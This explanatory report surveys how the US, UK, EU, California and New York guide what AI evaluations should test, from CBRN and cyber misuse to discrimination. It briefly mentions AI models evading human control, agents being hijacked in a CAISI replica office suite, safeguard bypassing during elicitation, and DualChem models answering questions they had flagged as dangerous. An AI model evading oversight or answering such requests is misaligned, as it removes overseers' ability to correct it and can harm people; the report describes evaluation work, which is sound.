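# Government guidance on which AI capabilities and risks evaluations should target

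## What it means for a government to say what AI evaluations should test

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing. Developers run evaluations on their own models, often before release. Their models are sometimes tested by third-party evaluators, meaning any organisation other than the developer, such as a university group, a specialist firm or a government institute. Since about 2023, governments have also tried to shape which evaluations exist. They pass laws, write codes and voluntary guidelines, sign testing agreements with companies and pay for new tests. Each time, someone has to decide what the tests should target. One official might want evidence on chemical weapons, another on racial discrimination in housing advice, and a third might prefer to let evaluators choose the subject.

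Good tests take money and scarce expertise, so a government's decision about what evaluations should test can matter well beyond its own laboratories. A published list of risks could draw private effort toward those risks and away from everything else. Disagreements about how governments should give this guidance are largely about the size of these two effects.

### Capabilities, propensities and safeguards

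A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when evaluators try to get its best performance, an effort they call elicitation. The usual methods include rewording prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, bypassing its safeguards, and building software that gives it access to files or the internet, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 essay from what is now the UK AI Security Institute. With too little elicitation, evaluators underestimate what the model can do.

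A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do unprompted or under ordinary use. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes one in which the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, had several language models recommend houses to would-be buyers and looked for racial bias and steering. Any of those models could presumably name a house in any neighbourhood, but the Alliance wanted to know which houses a model would recommend to which buyers. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the developer's protections hold up, for instance whether a model that refuses dangerous requests still refuses when a skilled attacker keeps rephrasing them.

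The same test questions can measure both what a model is able to do and how it behaves. DualChem is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that the company Scale AI released in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that typical accuracy, a measure of capability, was about 50%, and that the best models reached roughly 67%. Scale's researchers also studied behaviour and found that models which identified a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. The models also did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. A government that asks for "tests of chemical misuse" has not specified whether it wants capability or behaviour measured, so a developer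 could satisfy the request with accuracy scores alone.

There are also human uplift studies, which put people into the test. Some participants attempt a task with the model's help, others with existing tools such as internet search, and the difference between them is the uplift. UK AISI values these studies because they indicate what level of capability ought to cause concern, but finds them too slow and demanding to run on every subject. Official advice on them is still at an early stage: in November 2026 the US standards agency opened a draft for comment, under the title NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

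### What to test and how to test it

Much of what the US government published on evaluation in 2026 is about method. It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mostly from a small centre within it. That centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its documents carry the initials CAISI.

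In January 2026 CAISI released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software does the scoring. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. Adoption is voluntary, and NIST had announced no final version by early December. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that Practice 1.1 asks evaluators to define clear objectives and Practice 1.2 asks them to choose benchmarks that meet those objectives. The draft leaves the choice of objective to the evaluator.

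*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) also leaves the choice of what to test to evaluators. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published it in July 2026 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is written for third-party evaluators, who should first decide why they are running an evaluation, then define exactly what they want to measure, then check whether the tasks measure it. Someone interested in a model's grasp of graduate-level science, for example, has to define that ability precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and justify the choice of tasks. The document mentions comparing models and assessing the risk of cyber misuse only as examples of a purpose, and its steps apply equally to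 evaluations with other purposes.

Another NIST draft, from August 2026, goes further in this direction. It gives organisations a way to build their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests", according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An older draft, NIST AI 800-1, instead gives guidance on what to test. It covers one kind of harm, the deliberate misuse of models, and is for developers who need to manage that risk, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024).

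Advice on method, however, also affects what evaluators test. The International Network's document largely concerns automated capability tests and does not cover propensity evaluations, safeguard testing or uplift studies. The Network expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run. It also warns that choosing to automate can favour what a machine can score easily over what the evaluator cares about. A newcomer who follows good advice on method will therefore probably test capabilities that have clear right answers.

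Some commenters on AI 800-2 wanted NIST to recommend what to test as well as how to test it. NFHA applied the draft to its housing test and concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, in defining what to measure and why. With 17 other organisations, it asked NIST to state that evaluators must assess discriminatory outputs wherever civil rights law applies, and to put resources into benchmarks for housing, lending, criminal justice and several other fields. The researchers at Princeton University instead wanted evaluations to test reliability. They had evaluated 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. They define reliability to include whether an AI agent (a model that works through a task in steps, using software tools) gets the same result twice,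 handles a reworded instruction, and can predict when it is likely to fail.

Both requests seem reasonable, but each group is asking for its own subject to be tested. Any government that starts naming targets can expect more requests like these.

### From a harm to a threshold

A government that names targets also has to decide how precisely to name them. There are roughly four levels of precision, and AI-assisted cyberattack can illustrate each one.

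A government's loosest option is to name only a harm, for example by asking evaluators to find out whether AI models help people carry out cyberattacks. An evaluator could meet that request by testing a model on phishing emails, malware, or general knowledge of network security.

A government can narrow what evaluators test by naming a capability, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw without human help. This rules out phishing, but evaluators still have to choose the software and the tools the model may use, and they aren't told who the attacker is supposed to be. Using one capability to represent a whole field is also risky. UK AISI found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the rest.

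A threat model is a step-by-step account of how the capability would lead to the harm. In this case, an inexperienced attacker might use the AI model to get into a water company's office network, move from there to the machines that control the pumps, and switch the pumps off. UK AISI, whose own example is an attack on critical infrastructure, argues that without this kind of account nobody can turn test results into an assessment of risk. The threat model also affects how the test is designed. If the attacker is a beginner, the prompts should be ones a beginner would write, perhaps taken directly from recorded sessions with such users. But detailed threat models often depend on sensitive information about attackers and their methods, so the more detailed a threat model is, the less of it a government can publish.

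The most precise instruction is a test with a threshold, meaning a result at which a stated consequence follows. To test cyber skills, UK AISI extensively uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Software can score these tasks because the agent either finds the flag or doesn't. As an invented example, a government could specify 40 such tasks on a replica of a water company's network, a fixed computing budget, and a rule that any model that solves more than 20 needs extra safeguards before release. The evaluator would then decide almost nothing, and two evaluators should get comparable results. But if the government picked the wrong tasks, both evaluators would be wrong in the same way. In 2024 UK AISI described a full set of tests with thresholds fixed in advance as a longer-term ambition.

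### The instruments, by force

The same instruction, at any of these levels, can arrive as a law or as a blog post. The main instruments, in rough order of their force on the industry as a whole, are these:

| Instrument | Why anyone would follow it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legal penalties | The EU AI Act, which obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks |
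| Code that counts towards compliance | It offers a recognised way to show that a company meets the statute | The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 |
| Voluntary guideline | Reputation, customers' expectations, and the chance that it later becomes law | NIST AI 800-1, on deliberate misuse |
| Testing agreement | The terms, for those who sign | Scale AI's research agreement with CAISI |
| Grant or tender | Money, for those who win it | A call for proposals to build tests of cyber misuse |
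| Public statement of priorities | Nothing except knowledge of what the government cares about | UK AISI's 2024 list of testing areas |

Government guidance with little legal force can still influence what evaluations test. The agreement that Scale and the government announced in February 2025 binds nobody else, but it determined what Scale worked on. The company asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy and government relations, told FedScoop that the company could do the same in any domain officials care about.

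UK AISI's list imposed even less. It covered misuse of chemical, biological and cyber capabilities; effects on individuals and society, such as manipulating people's beliefs; systems that act autonomously in ways that might limit human oversight; and the strength of safeguards. UK AISI said it looked for subjects where the potential harm was greatest, where a government has special expertise, and where its work would not duplicate others'. It said it regularly reconsidered the list, and within a year it had added criminal misuse and social destabilisation to its work on societal effects.

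Governments also reveal their priorities through the tests they run and publish. Outsiders have had less of this evidence in the United States. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, described a centre that had $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget) and no permanent leader, and that had stopped publishing its research. The centre has since issued the draft on uplift, but officials have been less open about testing for hacking ability under Executive Order 14409. The White House disclosed neither the testing framework nor its metrics, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

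### The Oxford memo's claim and its warning

In January 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published a memo titled *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025). The memo is mostly about whether government institutes, contractors, grant-funded third parties or AI companies should build a given test. Towards the end, it lists measures that could help a market for evaluations grow, including guidance on what evaluations should target. It includes both the main hope for such guidance and the main worry about it.

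Thurnherr and colleagues reason that standards will probably take a long time to develop, so in the meantime public bodies could issue guidelines with clear expectations about which evaluations developers and third parties should build. A footnote gives the questions such guidelines would answer: what attributes or capabilities to check for, and which risks are most important. These questions belong to the two loosest levels, harm and capability. They suggest that such guidelines could lead private firms to invest in "the most useful evaluations", especially if governments present the guidelines as groundwork for evaluations that may one day be mandatory.

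They do not explain why, but the reason is probably commercial. A firm that builds a test of cyber misuse needs buyers. If a mandate looks likely, the firm can expect customers and start work before the law exists. If so, a guideline with no prospect of a mandate should have much less effect.

In a footnote to the same sentence, Thurnherr and colleagues caution that if governments signal specific expectations with too much confidence, third parties may be less able to experiment outside them. Again, they don't explain how this would happen. Perhaps funders and developers would treat the government's list as complete, and an evaluator with a test for something else would struggle to get money or access to models. The warning is about expectations that are both specific and overconfident, so it doesn't rule out specific guidance that is openly provisional. UK AISI's list, which was regularly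 revised, was arguably provisional in this way, though it's hard to know whether funders pay attention to the caveats.

Thurnherr and colleagues argue that both effects could occur but measure neither. They give no figures for private spending before and after a guideline, no interviews with evaluators who changed their plans, and no example of a guideline that narrowed a field. They do cite nine case studies of auditing in other industries, but to address how far public bodies should carry out and judge audits themselves. Their wording is cautious ("could, potentially"). The memo grew out of a workshop, and its 15 authors do not necessarily agree with every point in it.

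If both effects are real, they may well have the same cause. The more firmly a government commits itself to a list, the safer it is to invest in what is on the list, and the less reason anyone has to pay for the rest. There are four main positions on what governments should do. One is to name a few severe risks, chiefly to national security, and concentrate scarce testing effort on them. Another is to name many risks, with a small core that every developer must assess. A third is to set the targets but keep the tests classified, so that neither adversaries nor developers can study them. The fourth is to let evaluators choose what to test, and help them with methods, money and access to models.

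## The case for a short list of severe security risks

Public bodies that name only a few risks usually choose cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The argument for these choices rests on how severe the harm would be, how well evaluators can measure the relevant capabilities, and how much the work depends on knowledge that only the state holds.

Severity matters mainly because it affects whether a harm can be corrected in time. If a model steers home buyers by race, the harm accumulates over many decisions, and a regulator or court can find the pattern and order the company to fix it. After a pathogen escapes or a power grid fails, a correction comes too late. Evaluations therefore have to produce evidence about these risks before release, particularly when a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), because nobody can recall them.

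A government can fairly attach consequences to a test only if different evaluators would get roughly the same result. Software can score a capture-the-flag task, and an expert can check the answer to a chemistry question. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to score effects such as a model's influence on public trust in elections.

Private chemists can write difficult questions, but the people who know where past weapons programmes got stuck mostly work for defence and intelligence agencies or national laboratories, and much of what they know is secret. Scale AI's Max Fenkell described a similar division when discussing the company's chemistry benchmark. He told FedScoop that the company had the skill and capacity to build evaluations, while the government had expertise across the risks and the power to convene people. The National Fair Housing Alliance, by contrast, needed no secret information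 to test housing recommendations. A government with little money for testing should arguably spend it on evaluations nobody else can do.

The argument is only about where public effort adds most, so someone could accept it and still think that discrimination does more harm than chemical weapons. A harder problem is that the reasons for putting a risk on the list can conflict. Loss of control, meaning that a model evades the people meant to direct it, could be as severe as any cyberattack, but it is difficult to measure, and AI companies probably know more about it than any government. Officials who agree that the list should be short have disagreed about whether to include loss of control.

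### The American list

The US government has kept much the same core list of security risks under two presidents. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told NIST to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities that could cause harm, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. The order called the models that most worried the government "dual-use foundation models" and gave three examples of what they might do: make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enable "powerful offensive cyber operations", or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight". These security risks were a short list within a much wider programme that also covered civil rights, privacy and workers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

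Before that, in November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute had set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to bring in agencies with the relevant knowledge. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its subjects as the four CBRN threats, cyberattack, "critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, and more". The founding members were the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Defense (with the National Security Agency), Energy (with ten national laboratories) and Homeland Security (with the federal cybersecurity agency). Together they develop tests, assess risks and run exercises in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. No private evaluator could easily assemble such a group, so TRAINS is probably the best American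 illustration of the argument that governments have relevant knowledge that private evaluators lack.

The Trump administration kept the taskforce but changed the institute's name and remit. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI and complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been passed off as national security measures. The new centre would lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The same sentence, with "SI" in place of "AI", still appears on the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

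Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". It could mean a risk that evaluators can show in a test, one that has already caused harm somewhere, or one that the administration doesn't regard as speculative. If a model evaded its operators in a laboratory, loss of control would meet the first definition but might not meet the others. The statement dropped loss of control from its named examples and kept cyber, biology and chemistry, though the words "such as" leave room to add it. MacKenzie saw enough continuity to welcome the change, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, as the old core mission under a new name, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

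CAISI's work has always been somewhat broader than that sentence suggests. In a presentation to an advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) described national security evaluations in the cyber, chemical and biological domains, but also tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. CAISI staff had built a replica of an office software suite to see whether attackers could hijack AI agents working inside it. They had also studied whether models from the Chinese company DeepSeek advance the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. That study concerned what a model tends to say and had little to do with weapons. CAISI took it up because the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for such work. A government with a short list can evidently still add subjects it finds politically important.

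CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and CAISI later renegotiated them to match the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not break that count down by risk or explain what any developer changed as a result of the evaluations.

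The terms of access suit testing for severe misuse. Developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure what a model can do without first getting past its refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Under its memoranda with developers, CAISI can get a waiver of the usual terms of service, which would otherwise forbid its staff to attack the model. A university group would have to negotiate each of these permissions itself to run the same tests.

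All of this rests on a secretary's statement and on contracts, so a later secretary could rewrite the list as easily as Lutnick did. A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal noted in May 2026 that Congress had not yet put the centre into law. A House committee advanced a bill to do so the following month, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Two former officials have since told the Associated Press, in the report carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

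### The British list

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The announcement emphasised serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Crime was the main addition, and the government created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

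When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. The 2025 description of the institute's priorities did not mention bias or misinformation, and the government said that freedom of speech would not be a focus.

Even so, UK AISI's list is longer than the American one. Its research agenda, published in May 2025 after the institute changed its name, keeps the main subjects of its 2024 list, including autonomous systems and AI's influence on people's beliefs, alongside criminal misuse and societal resilience. UK AISI's much larger budget may explain part of the difference. If so, the right length for a list depends partly on how much testing a government can afford, and limited resources are a weaker reason for a short list in the UK than in the US.

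### The harms that California and New York name

American states have put their short lists into statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 much narrower than its predecessor and described it as a very light-touch approach that uses transparency to hold developers accountable.

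The law turns on its definition of "catastrophic risk", which the legal database AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The risk must be foreseeable and material. The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, and the harm must come from a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

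- provide "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident condition would exclude the harm from a model that gave harmful medical advice to thousands of people in separate conversations, however many of them died. The definition also appears to exclude cyberattacks that a human supervises, such as one in which an inexperienced attacker uses a model to break into a water company, approves each step and does $2 billion of damage. It would cover the same attack if an agent carried it out unsupervised. CAISI's focus on cybersecurity has no such limit, so a developer that tested only for the Californian risk could miss much of what the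 federal government cares about.

SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer relying on this exclusion has to know what a determined person could find without the model, which is close to the comparison researchers make in a human uplift study.

The main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they assess models against those thresholds, and how they use third parties to assess the risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of the assessments and results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. They also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally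 to the state, normally every three months. California therefore names the harms but lets developers choose the tests and thresholds. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this kind of arrangement. In it, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

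New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words as California's law. The legislature replaced the Act's original 2025 text, and New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) shows that the current version, from April 2026, has the same thresholds of harm, three kinds of conduct and exclusions. The duties in New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) also follow California's closely, though developers must describe their practices "in detail". The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI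 Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law, which starts in 2027.

The official lists overlap on weapons and cyberattack, but they treat loss of control very differently:

| Official list | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Powerful offensive operations | Named |
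| TRAINS taskforce, November 2024 | The same four, plus conventional military capabilities | Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | Not named |
| UK AISI research agenda, May 2025 | Chemical and biological | Cyber misuse | Named, under autonomous systems |
| CAISI remit, June 2025 | Biosecurity and chemical weapons | Cybersecurity | Not named |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Only without meaningful human oversight | Named |

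California has also made its list of harms hard to revise. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who has to comply. The law schedules no such review for the definition of "catastrophic risk", so adding a new kind of harm would require legislators to act on their own initiative.

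### Deciding whether a costly test is worth requiring

Even a short list of risks can be expensive to evaluate if each one calls for expensive tests. The EU faces this problem because EU law obliges regulators to act proportionately when they enforce the AI Act's duty to evaluate systemic risks. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) tried to turn that legal principle into a method. Of the 22 authors, nine work at the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, and two at its Joint Research Centre. They wrote in a personal capacity, and Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026), a notice on a Commission website, says that the paper does not commit the AI Office.

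Regulators first ask whether an evaluation is suitable, meaning that it provides some minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues judge this by whether the test reflects real conditions, can detect meaningful changes in performance, is tied closely enough to the risk in question, and meets the standards of measurement science. A test that every leading model passes, or that every model fails, would do badly on the second criterion.

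The next step is to compare the tests to see which are necessary. A test is necessary for the level of information it gives if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, computing, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model. Suppose three tests score 3, 6 and 5 for information and cost €10,000, €40,000 and €70,000. The third is unnecessary because the second gives more information for less money. The first two are both necessary because the second is more informative but the first costs less.

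Finally, regulators decide whether the burden of each remaining test clearly outweighs what they would learn from it. That depends on how risky the model looks so far, how certain that estimate is, and how large the provider is. For example, a €40,000 test is a trivial expense for Google but might be a serious one for a small company.

Mougan and colleagues apply the method to a case in which a malicious person uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests. In HonestCyberEval, evaluators show the model the sections of code where they have planted flaws, which makes the test cheap but unrealistic. BountyBench resembles the work of real security experts and covers a wider range of tasks, but evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the firmest statistical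 results, but it appears to be the most expensive.

CyberGym is suitable for this case because it is realistic and closely tied to the scenario, though it omits other kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption. It is also necessary, because neither of the cheaper tests can match its most informative results. Whether a regulator should require it depends on the model. If a model fails HonestCyberEval even when evaluators point it to the faulty code, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world, and making a small provider pay for CyberGym would be hard to justify. If the model passes, the regulator has learned little, because the task was artificially easy. The regulator could then require BountyBench and, if doubts remain, CyberGym. The EU's precautionary principle is a reason to continue until the regulator is reasonably confident in its risk estimate.

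This seems a sensible way to keep a short list affordable, though it probably saves less for frontier models than for others. The most capable models are most likely to pass the cheap test, so their developers should expect to pay for the expensive ones too. The method also lacks a scale for measuring how informative a test is. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that a test can be more informative about one aspect of a risk than another, so a single score like those in the example above is a simplification. They treat the comparison of tests as unfinished research that will still require judgement.

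More importantly for the choice of targets, regulators can use the method to compare tests of the same risk, but not to decide whether a euro spent on cyber tests would do more good on tests of manipulation. Mougan and colleagues suggest that proportionality favours specific cases that represent a much wider range of risks, but they don't show that cyberattack or any other case represents such a range.

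### Serious risks that are hard to measure

Critics can use the suitability step as an argument against a short list. If nobody has a good test for a risk, a regulator can't easily justify requiring one. Without a requirement, there is less reason to pay for developing the test, so the risk stays hard to measure. Meanwhile, cyber evaluations keep improving because they were already good enough to require. Over time, the official list could reflect how well risks can be measured more than how dangerous they are, and serious risks such as loss of control or gradual manipulation of opinion would be overlooked.

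How far this happens is an empirical question, but the objection is plausible for the word "demonstrable", because that word makes measurability part of the remit. The objection is weaker against short lists in general, since SB 53 lists only three kinds of conduct and one of them, evading control, is among the hardest things in the field to test.

The listed risks are also harder to measure than supporters of the list tend to suggest. Scale's researchers wanted to know how much a model could help a novice with chemistry, but accuracy on 600 questions is only indirect evidence of that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety researchers should focus on measuring harmful uplift, whereas current evaluations emphasise fixed benchmarks. But NIST's advice on uplift studies is still a draft, open for comment until 22 February. If chemistry and biology belong on the list while guidance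 on their best tests is still in draft, then difficulty of measurement is a weak reason for leaving other risks off.

Defenders of the short list can reply that other laws and bodies deal with the remaining risks. Fair housing law already forbids discrimination, whether or not a model is involved, and consumer protection law covers many kinds of deception. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (Public.Law, 2026) states that duties in New York's RAISE Act add to those under other laws. At the federal level, the AI Action Plan encourages regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Within NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory runs a separate programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, on the positive and negative effects of AI in use.

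This reply is strongest for harms that have an older law and an agency to enforce it. Even there, the agency needs tests and access to models, and CAISI's agreements give priority to national security. A clause that preserves duties under other laws does not create new ones. The other bodies may also be becoming less able to address such harms. The AI Action Plan directs NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that use AI, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In March 2026 NIST listed a revised framework as upcoming work.

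No older law covers loss of control. California requires large developers to assess the risk, and New York will from January, but each developer sets its own threshold and chooses its own test. CAISI's remit doesn't mention loss of control, so a state official who doubted a developer's result might have no federal test to check it against.

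## The case for a wide list with a required core

A short list of security risks leaves out harms that people already report from AI models, such as discrimination, leaks of personal data and sexual images made without consent. Supporters of a wider list argue that these harms are severe too, and that few developers will test for them properly unless a government asks. A wide list can still have a compulsory core. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies that put advanced models on the market must assess four risks for every such model and search for others across a much broader field.

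### Harm through reach

The argument for a short list is based on the view that harm is most serious when it is sudden and irreversible. An AI model can also do serious harm because it is widely used. Suppose a model slightly underrates job applicants with foreign names. Those applicants can look for work elsewhere if only one employer uses it, but if most of a country's recruitment software runs on it, they face the same disadvantage at most employers. A court might eventually order a correction, but it couldn't restore the years they spent out of work.

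The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. That impact may come from a model's reach, or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A list limited to weapons and cyberattack would leave out much of what this definition covers.

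Accidents in ordinary use also belong on the list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a commentary from the company that runs a leading platform for sharing AI models, argues that the main systemic harm will probably be unintentional, as businesses put immature models into many services at once. One of its examples is an outage like the one in 2024 that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, but caused by AI-generated code. Another is a model that summarises case histories for an agency deciding on unemployment benefits. Neither example involves an attacker, so a threat model that starts with one would miss both.

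Supporters of a wide list also say that the evidence favours them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Code's drafters that they had neglected current, documented risks to fundamental rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) makes a similar case. It cites research in which more advanced models still discriminate, but covertly, which suggests that better models won't remove the problem by themselves.

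Supporters' best argument, I think, is that outsiders lack the access to study some risks. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large collection of training images, only because its makers had left it open to inspection. Most developers keep their training data private, so for most models the developer may be the only one able to look for such material. Independent testing can't replace a duty on the developer to check.

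The claim that risks outside an official list go untested is less certain. Hugging Face predicted in 2024 that work on the risks listed in a code would leave better-evidenced ones short of resources, but nobody had yet signed the code. The National Fair Housing Alliance ran its housing test without a government list requiring it, and needed only the models' answers to do so.

### What the Code tells providers to look for

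The AI Act's duty to evaluate systemic risks is presumed to apply to any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way to meet that duty. Nine independent experts chaired the work on its safety chapter, which is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

The list, in Appendix 1 of the chapter, begins with five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then gives examples, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to animals, concentration of power and false or hateful content.

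The appendix then lists 37 possible sources of risk:

- 14 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, long-term planning, evading human oversight and controlling physical systems;
- 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, "hallucination" (making things up) and acting without regard to legal duties;
- 13 affordances and other sources, meaning features of a model's surroundings, such as its access to tools, its number of users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

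None of these sources is a risk in itself. A model that plans well may be useful and harmless, but a provider has reason to worry if the model also has access to a power grid and resists correction. The 37 sources are best understood as prompts for a provider's search for risks.

Last come the four "specified systemic risks", which form the compulsory core:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop or use.
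- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers.

Three of these four also appear in California's law. The fourth, manipulation, is a European addition and is defined more narrowly than the word suggests. A model that misleads millions of people about medicine because it is often wrong would probably not count, since nobody planned the distortion. That harm would have to qualify as a risk to public health instead.

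The Code names harms and capabilities but leaves providers to write the scenarios in which each risk could occur, choose the tests and set the thresholds, which the Code calls "tiers". Two companies could therefore assess the same four risks with quite different tests.

### Two routes to a test

Under Measure 2.1, a risk can reach the testing stage in two ways. The four specified risks reach it automatically, because a provider must treat them as identified for every model the chapter covers, even if it expects to find nothing.

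For each risk, the provider must write scenarios, run state-of-the-art evaluations, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Independent external evaluators must also test the model unless the provider cannot find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. The provider must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

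Every risk outside the Code's required four has to be found through an open search. The Code mentions discrimination several times, for example, but does not make it one of the four.

First, the provider lists risks that the model could pose and that might be systemic. It has to draw on the examples in Appendix 1, which include risks to non-discrimination, so it can't overlook them. It must also take account of outside research, incidents involving similar models, and relevant information from the European Commission's AI Office. For example, it would have to take account of a finding that rival models rank job applicants by ethnicity.

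Next, the provider analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. For discrimination, the sources would include discriminatory bias and the number of people using the model. To count as systemic, a risk must also meet the Act's definition. Discrimination in hiring plausibly has a significant impact and can spread at scale, but it is much harder to show that it is specific to the most advanced models. A provider could argue that it is not, because small and old models discriminate too. A critic might answer that only an advanced model can discriminate covertly, or that employers trust it with decisions they would never have given to a weaker one.

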